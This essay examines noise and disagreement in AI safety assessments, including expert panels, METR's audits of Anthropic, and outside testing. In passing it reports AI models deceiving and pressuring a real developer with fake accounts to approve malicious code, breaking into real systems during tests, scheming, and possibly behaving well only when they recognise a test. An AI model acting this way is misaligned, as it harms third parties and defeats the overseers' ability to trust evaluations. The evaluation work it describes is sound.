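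Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted differences between judgments of the same case. They measure it with a "noise audit", in which people judge identical cases separately. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports that 828 executives typically expected experts' judgments to vary by about 10%. In an audit of one insurance company, the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between claims adjusters. Criminal judges vary about as much. In a study that Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

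These figures suggest that executives are poor at guessing how noisy judgments are, though they don't show how noisy AI assessment is. An audit can measure that noise without anyone knowing the right answer. A developer could give the same test results, transcripts and staff comments to five people qualified to make its capability decisions, and ask each for the probability that the model has crossed a threshold. If the answers ran from 5% to 60%, the company would learn that its assessment could depend heavily on whom it asked.

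### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement between two experts is the share of cases on which they give the same verdict. This measure overstates how much they agree when one verdict is much more common than the other.

| | B says "safe" | B says "dangerous" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says "safe" | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A says "dangerous" | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

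They agree on 90 answers. But two people who labeled answers at random, each calling 90% of them safe, would both say "safe" 81% of the time and both say "dangerous" 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the experts used:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

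A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are commonly called "fair", and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

Raw agreement is less informative the rarer a danger is. If one expert calls two answers in 100 dangerous and the other calls none dangerous, they agree 98% of the time, but kappa is zero. The second expert could have given the same labels without reading the answers. Similarly, in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators agreed more than 97% of the time on whether a social media post was a scam, but kappa was lower than for adult content because scams were both rare and harder to label consistently.

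A drawback of kappa is that the same number of disagreements can produce very different scores. If half of the 100 answers had been dangerous and the experts had still split on ten, kappa would have been 0.80. A developer should therefore publish the whole table. In this one, the most useful fact for a safety decision is that the experts agreed on only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them called dangerous.

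### Ratings of harmful answers

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a study of medical language models, had two graders label answers for harm without seeing each other's ratings. They agreed on 82.8% of the labels, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22. Nearly all the disagreements were over unintelligible or evasive answers in Hausa, a West African language, to someone describing an emergency. One grader looked for harmful content and found none. The other thought that failing to tell a person in danger what to do was itself harmful. Either definition is defensible, but the rubric did not specify which to use. The same graders reached a kappa of 0.70 on clinical correctness.

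Experts with similar training can disagree even when they use the same rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 language model answers on eight factors. Their agreement scored between 0.09 and 0.30 on a reliability measure where 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could lead to a death, and least about ADHD.

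Much of this disagreement was systematic. Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher ratings than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A developer could therefore change its results by changing which experts it hires, even if they all rate honestly. Asking more people cancels out random differences, but it doesn't show whether the strict or the lenient psychiatrists are right. Having every new expert rate a few answers that earlier experts had already rated would expose differences in strictness.

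Clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) agreed far more, with a reliability of about 0.77. They answered narrower questions, such as whether the chatbot had confirmed that a user was having suicidal thoughts and whether it had guided the user to human care. Such questions are easier to agree on than how safe a response was overall. The two studies also differed in other ways, so the narrower questions may not explain the whole gap.

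People also agree more about which of two things is worse than about how bad either one is. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, four annotators ranked categories of prompts by harmfulness almost identically (a correlation of 0.99). But one annotator's typical rating was 2 and another's was 4, and agreement on severity was only moderate. This makes capability thresholds harder to apply, because they require an absolute judgment. Testers may reliably notice that a new model is more dangerous than the last one and still disagree about whether it is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

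When annotators judged models' answers instead of prompts, kappa averaged just 0.31. Two annotators agreed on 382 answers and called 17.5% of them harmful. A fifth person settled the 143 disputed answers and called 57 of them (40%) harmful, so nearly half of all the answers labeled harmful had been in dispute. The fifth person's opinion is no more certain than the others', but a developer that counted only unanimous findings would have missed many possibly harmful answers, which is a reason to look again at answers on which annotators disagree.

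How well red teamers agree can depend on the model. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two raters, was 0.818 for harm ratings of GPT-4o but 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Sonnet's answers may have been more ambiguous, or so few may have been harmful that chance agreement was high. A follow-up on eight models, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), found that most disagreements were over whether an answer was "not at all" or "mildly" harmful, and that raters almost never gave the same answer ratings at opposite ends of the scale. These disagreements matter little unless a threshold lies between the two ratings.

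Some studies report high agreement. Two annotators in *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety test, agreed on 94.4% of 500 prompts, with a kappa of 0.82. They judged whether each request was harmful, which is usually easier than judging whether a long answer would help someone carry it out.

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and raw agreement can also overstate how well these judges match experts. An automated judge in *MHSafeEval* (2026) matched expert annotators on 77.9% to 86.8% of mental health conversations. *MHSafeEval* describes this as strong alignment, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only "fair" at 0.327 to 0.387.

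### What biologists and chemists reported

None of those studies concerned weapons. The closest public evidence is in Anthropic's system cards, but the company published no agreement statistics for its biology and chemistry experts in April or September.

The April ratings of Mythos Preview had a median of 2 out of 4, with two 3s and no 4s. If there were 13 experts, there would be a strong consensus if the other 11 had all given a 2. But the median would be the same if six of them had given a 0 and five a 2. Readers could not tell whether the panel had agreed that the model saved experts time or had split over whether it was any use.

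Anthropic did use the spread of the ratings in one of its criteria. It would have counted the results as a meaningful sign of the novel-weapons threshold if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given a 4. On a panel of 13, that takes five people. The rule prevents one easily impressed expert from deciding the result. However, it could miss a model that matches world leaders in a single specialty, because perhaps only one or two people on the panel would know enough about that specialty to notice. A developer could respond to a lone 4 by asking another specialist in the same field to read the same transcript.

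In September, the experts who assessed Mythos 5.1 disagreed sharply. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0, the lowest rating. Anthropic disclosed this in the text and published a chart with a dot for each expert, which is better than reporting a median, but it did not explain the 0. The third chemist may have had stricter standards. Each expert also rated a scenario they had developed with the model, so the third may have chosen a harder one or had an unlucky session. If the chemists had graded one another's transcripts, Anthropic could have learned whether their standards differed or the quality of the model's work did.

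Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor Mythos 5 rated the newer model the same or lower. This comparison is more informative than comparing medians because each biologist's strictness affects both ratings, although a biologist's standards may have risen between June and September.

In another exercise that month, five teams of biologists and language model specialists used the model to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had only general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists with the model could largely make up for their lack of expertise. That may be right, but the graders' scores may also have been too noisy to separate good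 plans from mediocre ones. Data on how closely the graders agreed about each plan would help readers choose between these explanations.

In an April trial, several outside experts independently graded plans that ten biologists had written with Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have calculated how far the graders agreed. The company would have considered it notable if graders had judged even one plan both credible and greatly improved by the model, but it did not specify how many graders had to think so.

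The November results for Mythos 5.2 depend even more on a single average. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the card, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken an average of 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The quoted passages omit the number of graders and the range of their estimates. Three graders who said 12, 15 and 18 days would average 15, as would three who said 3, 10 and 32. In the second case, replacing one grader could change the average by more than the reported difference between the models. The passages do include the highest feasibility score so far, 3 out of 10, which is more useful than an average for ruling out a danger.

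Panels that grade whole companies can hide disagreement in the same way. For the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked independent experts to grade seven developers in six areas and averaged the results. Anthropic came first with a C+. The average alone does not show whether the panel broadly agreed or was divided between A's and D's. The experts also worked from the same evidence file, so any omission from it could have misled all of them.

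### Eight weeks of argument

Discussion can clear up a misread question, but some disagreements remain afterward. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 and published the results in March 2024. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100, and 11 who were skeptical. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and the worried participants were specialists in the field. Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

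| Median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |

Many participants said that their estimates had changed for reasons other than the arguments. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding did not explain the gap.

The institute also asked participants to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the answer to even a top question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.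 The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with medians of 30% and 40% for a range of very bad outcomes from AI.

A theorem by Robert Aumann gives a reason to look for such differences in outlook. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, he proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs cannot knowingly disagree. Real people are not perfectly rational, and both groups said that whether their peers changed their minds would strongly influence them.

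The project is partly dated because the participants were arguing about much weaker models than today's. The institute also chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap is not typical of experts in general. Researchers in other fields seem to get more out of such projects. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

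Two virologists reading the same protocol have much more evidence to work from than people forecasting the year 2100. But when a developer asks its staff for the chance of a catastrophe, their answers will depend partly on general views about the future, which another month with the model would not change. Weighting people by their past accuracy would not resolve the disagreement either, because nobody has a record of predicting catastrophes. If two estimates still differ, the developer should report both and say which one it acted on.

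### Facts, definitions and acceptable risk

Two experts who disagree about whether a model is "too dangerous" may still agree about what it can do. The chemists who gave Mythos 5.1 a 3 and a 0 may have disagreed about what it could do, and other specialists could investigate that by reading the transcripts or repeating the sessions.

The graders of the Hausa answers had read the same text but disagreed about what "harm" meant, so they needed a clearer definition, not more testing. Capability thresholds cause the same difficulty. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepted in its August risk report that its models may significantly help people trying to make novel weapons, but concluded that they did not "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Someone who accepted both findings would have put the models over the threshold as Anthropic worded it in April but under it as reworded in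 May. The wording also matters for research automation, where METR and Anthropic disagreed about the threshold but not the risk.

People can also agree on what a model does and what the threshold means, yet disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The researchers suspected this was one reason the psychiatrists disagreed about suicide. Neither side in such a disagreement has to be mistaken. A virologist can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but has no special authority to decide how much epidemic risk is worth taking for faster medical research.

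A developer could separate these disagreements by asking each expert what the model did, whether that meets the threshold as written, and whether they would release the model. If the experts agreed on the first answer but not the second, the developer would know to rewrite its threshold instead of running more tests, which it couldn't learn by asking only whether the model is safe.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

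Experts sometimes agree on a conclusion but disagree about the evidence for it, and counting only their conclusions misses that disagreement. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not the company's case for it.

Experts may also agree because they have learned to judge in the same way. For *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful programming requests, three of the researchers labeled 1,000 answers and reached kappas of 0.91 to 0.95. They had first discussed the labels, extended the definitions and picked out examples. This is good practice, but their agreement could come from either the written definitions or unrecorded discussions. Someone could test this by giving the published definitions to a qualified outsider and checking whether the outsider chose the same labels. AI developers could use the same test to check whether they have written down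 a judgment well enough for outsiders to apply it.

Besides sharing definitions, colleagues use the same internal tools, hear the same stories about a model and often know its test scores before they rate it. If their errors are correlated, adding people improves accuracy much less than it would if the errors were independent. For *n* people whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the average of their estimates is about as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. At a correlation of 0.5, 16 employees, or even a thousand, are equivalent to fewer than two independent people. Nobody has published this correlation for AI company staff, but a developer could estimate it from its employees' errors on questions with known answers.

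Outside specialists can share a blind spot too. In April, several of Anthropic's red teamers independently concluded that Mythos Preview was most helpful on subjects the user knew least about. One of them warned that people may be worse at recognizing mistakes outside their own field. If so, each additional specialist would probably have reported the same thing and made the finding look stronger. Anthropic could check by having a chemist grade the chemistry advice that had impressed the virologists.

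## Re-testing a model independently compared with auditing the developer's records

Employees who agree about a model may share a blind spot, so someone outside the company eventually has to check their conclusion. An outsider can test the model and form a separate judgment, or audit the company's records, such as survey forms, drafts and transcripts, to learn how the employees reached theirs. METR did both at Anthropic in 2026 and found different problems with each method.

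### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most ambitious attempt to reach its own view was its assessment, published on November 5, of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted by Mowshowitz. A randomized trial would have measured AI's effect more directly, but Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that METR's own trial had become unreliable by February because too many developers refused to work without AI.

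In its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's benchmark index, the AECI, and estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the scores gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference between 1.4 and 1.9 may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

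Scores for unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and had otherwise kept its old pace. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and preferred a reading in between, with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A one-time jump and a faster trend lead to different forecasts, because a jump may not repeat, while a faster trend may well continue. Both readings fit the data, which is not surprising given the uncertainty in the scores. The later trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, and the error range for Mythos 5.1 alone (158 to 169) covers more than four months of growth at that pace.

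METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the 1.9-fold speedup, with substantial uncertainty. If the causes simply add up, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It had no decisive evidence about AI's share, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

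### How much of this was METR's own judgment

METR's main finding is that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. This claim is broader than the AECI estimate and depends on more judgment. Brinsa writes that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment reached this conclusion, which suggests that some did not. METR should expect critics to ask who disagreed and why, as they would if a developer wrote in a risk report that most of its staff thought a model was safe.

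METR's staff had already disagreed about a related figure in July. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that if each line was as good as before, standard economic models imply that AI coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. Kwa also noted that Claude had checked the math but no second person had.

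Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence apparently changed their minds. That is a good reason to trust their conclusion more than a typical expert impression, since people who find what they expected deserve more suspicion. METR could strengthen such a study by having each member write down an estimate before the work begins and again before the team discusses its findings, then publishing both sets of estimates.

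METR also depended on Anthropic for its evidence. According to Brinsa, it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it judged them from the company's scores and from what researchers told it. For example, it concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". METR reached its conclusions independently, but it might not have noticed if Anthropic had run a benchmark badly.

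Readers are in an even weaker position. METR disclosed at the top of its assessment that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had secured the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers can at least tell how much they are taking on trust. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

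The chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on commercial grounds to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but its agreement is weak confirmation because both relied on much of the same data.

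A second qualified team could read the same files under a confidentiality agreement and estimate the speedup without knowing METR's answer. If it also estimated a speedup of about two, with AI responsible for most of the speedup, the public would have a reason to believe METR without seeing any trade secrets. If it estimated 1.2, the public would learn that the answer depended heavily on who read the files.

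### Testing before a release

Testers who work with the model itself can depend less on the developer's records. METR often measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it expects the model to succeed half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. It runs the model on many tasks of known length and fits a curve to the successes and failures. If a developer's staff had overlooked an ability or talked themselves out of believing in it, a high score on such a test would reveal the mistake, whatever they had written down.

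But outsiders' tests saturate too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. An outsider who can no longer rule out a dangerous ability with a fixed test faces the same choice as the developer, and has usually spent much less time with the model.

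Automatic grading also misses problems that human reviewers catch. METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a few of the real software tasks from its developer trial. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review. A realistic test therefore needs human graders, who may disagree with one another as much as a developer's experts do.

Even when outsiders run the tests, some of the assurance comes from the developer. Before METR published its results on GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. This was sensible because a tester who sees only a model's replies can hardly tell, for example, whether the company trained it on similar tasks. But if the answers were wrong, even a careful test could produce the wrong result.

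Independent testers also have limited time. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which was too short to show how the model behaves over months of research. METR (2025) reported that it had evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it in November 2025. Testing before a release gives the company a chance to act on the results, but it also means the tester has to meet a deadline the company sets.

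Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute's best-known disagreement with Anthropic concerns Mythos 5, which the institute tested in July, after Anthropic had published the model's system card. During the test, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and the company agreed that this was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been better trained or more aware of being tested.

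Running the test again would not settle that disagreement, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would pass again. Transcripts of ordinary use, which the developer holds, would be better evidence. The episode also shows that testing can put people outside the experiment at risk, as it did the developer whom the model pressured.

### Whether outside testers have disagreed with developers

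Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed so often that Apollo advised against deploying that version. Anthropic published the advice in its May 2025 system card and released a later version that it judged to have improved. Apollo's test served its purpose by finding a fault while there was still time to fix it, but Anthropic itself judged whether the fix had worked.

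Other disagreements, such as whether Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed its research threshold, have been more about how to describe a result than how much risk there was.

These cases show that outsiders do disagree, but not how often. Developers have mostly chosen who tests their models, and a tester's private complaint may lead to a fix that nobody outside hears about. Readers also can't tell whether a tester who endorsed a release would have felt free to oppose it. Publishing each tester's first report, with a date and a note of what the company changed afterward, would help with all of these problems.

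### An audit from the risk report alone

METR's October review was an audit based only on a finished document, the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

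A careful reader can learn a good deal from a written argument. In the August risk report, Anthropic rests its claim that unknown, pervasive and severe misalignment is very unlikely on four arguments, each of which concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely":

- Its experience with earlier models.
- Its experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment.
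- The particular training that produced the current models.
- The results of its alignment tests on the current models.

Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they can fail separately. Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 20% before considering any of them, and each argument divides the odds by three. Four independent arguments would reduce the chance to about 0.3%. If all four depended on the same assumption and so counted as only one argument, it would be about 8%.

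The current assessment and Anthropic's experience with earlier models could well share the assumption that models behave the same way during tests as they do at other times. A model that recognized tests and behaved well during them would look safe in the current assessment, and an earlier model that did the same would have given Anthropic false reassurance. Anthropic lists among the section's limitations that models may be aware of tests more often than it believes. An auditor who has only the report can notice this weakness and ask how much it affects the conclusion. Finding out whether the models actually behave differently during tests requires access to the models or their transcripts. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument, which is of limited use as an independent check on whether Claude is misaligned.

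### What opening the records turns up

Auditors can find more when they see the material behind a developer's argument. In May, METR had the questionnaire from the Opus 4.6 survey, so it could identify the leading wording, which no test of the model would have revealed. But METR needed evidence from outside the company's files to judge whether the survey's conclusion was right.

Auditors also choose what to leave out of their reviews. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's report relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, and that METR had not reviewed whether the company was right to keep this evidence private. METR had been better placed to judge such decisions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), when Anthropic gave it drafts with and without the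 redactions. An auditor with both versions can tell the public whether the redacted passages change the overall assessment without revealing what they contain.

Just preparing records for an outsider can expose a mistake. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access but had been set up wrongly. Anthropic had found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company came across a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

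METR's request led Anthropic to find the missing transcripts itself, because the company had to go through its files for a reader who might notice a gap. The fourth incident had taken place in January, so Anthropic had held evidence of it for about seven months without knowing. An outsider testing Opus 4.6 during that time could have seen similar behavior only by happening to recreate similar conditions.

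Even a full set of records contains only what people wrote or what software logged. An auditor would have had few records showing how the Responsible Scaling Officer reached the April judgment of Mythos Preview, or why an employee decided that raising a doubt was not worth the trouble. Interviews can recover some of this information if the auditor chooses whom to interview and speaks to them without a manager present. They work best soon after the decision, before people have settled on a tidier account of it.

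### Who controls what the public sees

METR's terms at Anthropic changed a lot during 2026.

| METR's work | What it could use | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the research section, May | Risk report, survey questions, other private evidence | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
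| Assessment of research speed, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| Embedded team, which Anthropic announced in October | Employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |

Anthropic could have vetoed two reviews but let both appear in full. It cut most of the best evidence from the assessment for which METR had far greater access. The difference is understandable because most of what METR had in October was material Anthropic had already written for a report, while in November METR had details of how the company trains its models. Deeper access makes the evaluator better informed, but the public may learn only the evaluator's opinion.

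A veto is worse than a redaction because METR can describe the gaps a redaction leaves, while readers may never learn that a vetoed report existed.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biosecurity, and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to own no shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

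This is a real improvement on the October review, which was limited to the document, but it won't satisfy everyone. A month earlier, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that an accountant with comparable ties could audit a company's books.

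METR's November findings weaken the argument about independence, because METR published a less comfortable conclusion than Anthropic's own. It also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. The argument about authority is stronger, because METR could not insist on a planned check that Anthropic dropped partway through the assessment. The check concerned how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

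Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison leaves out the supervisors' legal powers, which don't depend on the bank's goodwill. An agreement with the company could provide a little of that protection by fixing the list of checks at the start and requiring the company to publicly explain any it cancels. Anything more would require legislators to act. Mowshowitz, for example, has suggested that Congress subpoena the full METR report.

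### Cost and speed

The acceleration assessment took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, not counting Anthropic staff time. That is little work compared with developing a model, but few people are qualified to do it, and METR has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The assessment was also slow. Anthropic released several models during the work and announced Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published.

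Reviewing a developer's document takes less work than re-testing its model, but it has also been slow. METR's review of the February risk report came out in May, and its review of the August misalignment section came out in late October. Neither could have influenced the release of the models that the reports covered. METR's plan from late 2025 to assess each company periodically, instead of one model at a time, would spread the work over several releases. But an unusual new model might then wait months for review, so a quick test before release would still be necessary.

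### Matching the check to the claim

Testing is the better choice when a developer claims that a model cannot do something specific, such as find a way past a safeguard, because one success disproves the claim. Testing also works for internal safeguards. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this. Reviewers who only read the system's documentation would probably have missed at least some of the vulnerabilities, because the people who wrote it presumably thought the system worked.

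Auditing is useful for settling disputes about what a threshold means. No test of the model could have shown whether Anthropic was right in April to interpret "significantly help" narrowly, or whether its July definition of a doubling was better than the previous one. An auditor could check when the company adopted each interpretation, who objected, and which results it had already seen.

A staff impression that a model is "not close" to replacing researchers needs both independent re-testing and an audit of the records, because an outsider can't refute it in ten days and the records behind it may be sparse. METR's embedded team could do better if the agreement lets its members use new models in their own research for as long as Anthropic's staff do. They could then form the same kind of impression with less at stake, although after a year in the same offices their views might drift toward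 those of Anthropic's staff. Rotating the team's members would help, but the team would lose some experience.

Claims about hidden misalignment are the hardest to check by re-testing alone or by auditing records alone. Tests can miss misalignment in a model that recognizes it is being tested, and the developer's written argument can rest on those same tests. An evaluator would want to be free to draw its own random samples of transcripts from ordinary internal use and to build new tests that the company has not seen.

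An evaluator who reads the developer's reasoning before testing the model may find it hard to imagine a different answer, which would make the re-test less valuable. To avoid this, METR's embedded staff could first use the model, write down their own probability that it has crossed a threshold, and give that number to someone outside Anthropic for safekeeping before they open the company's files.
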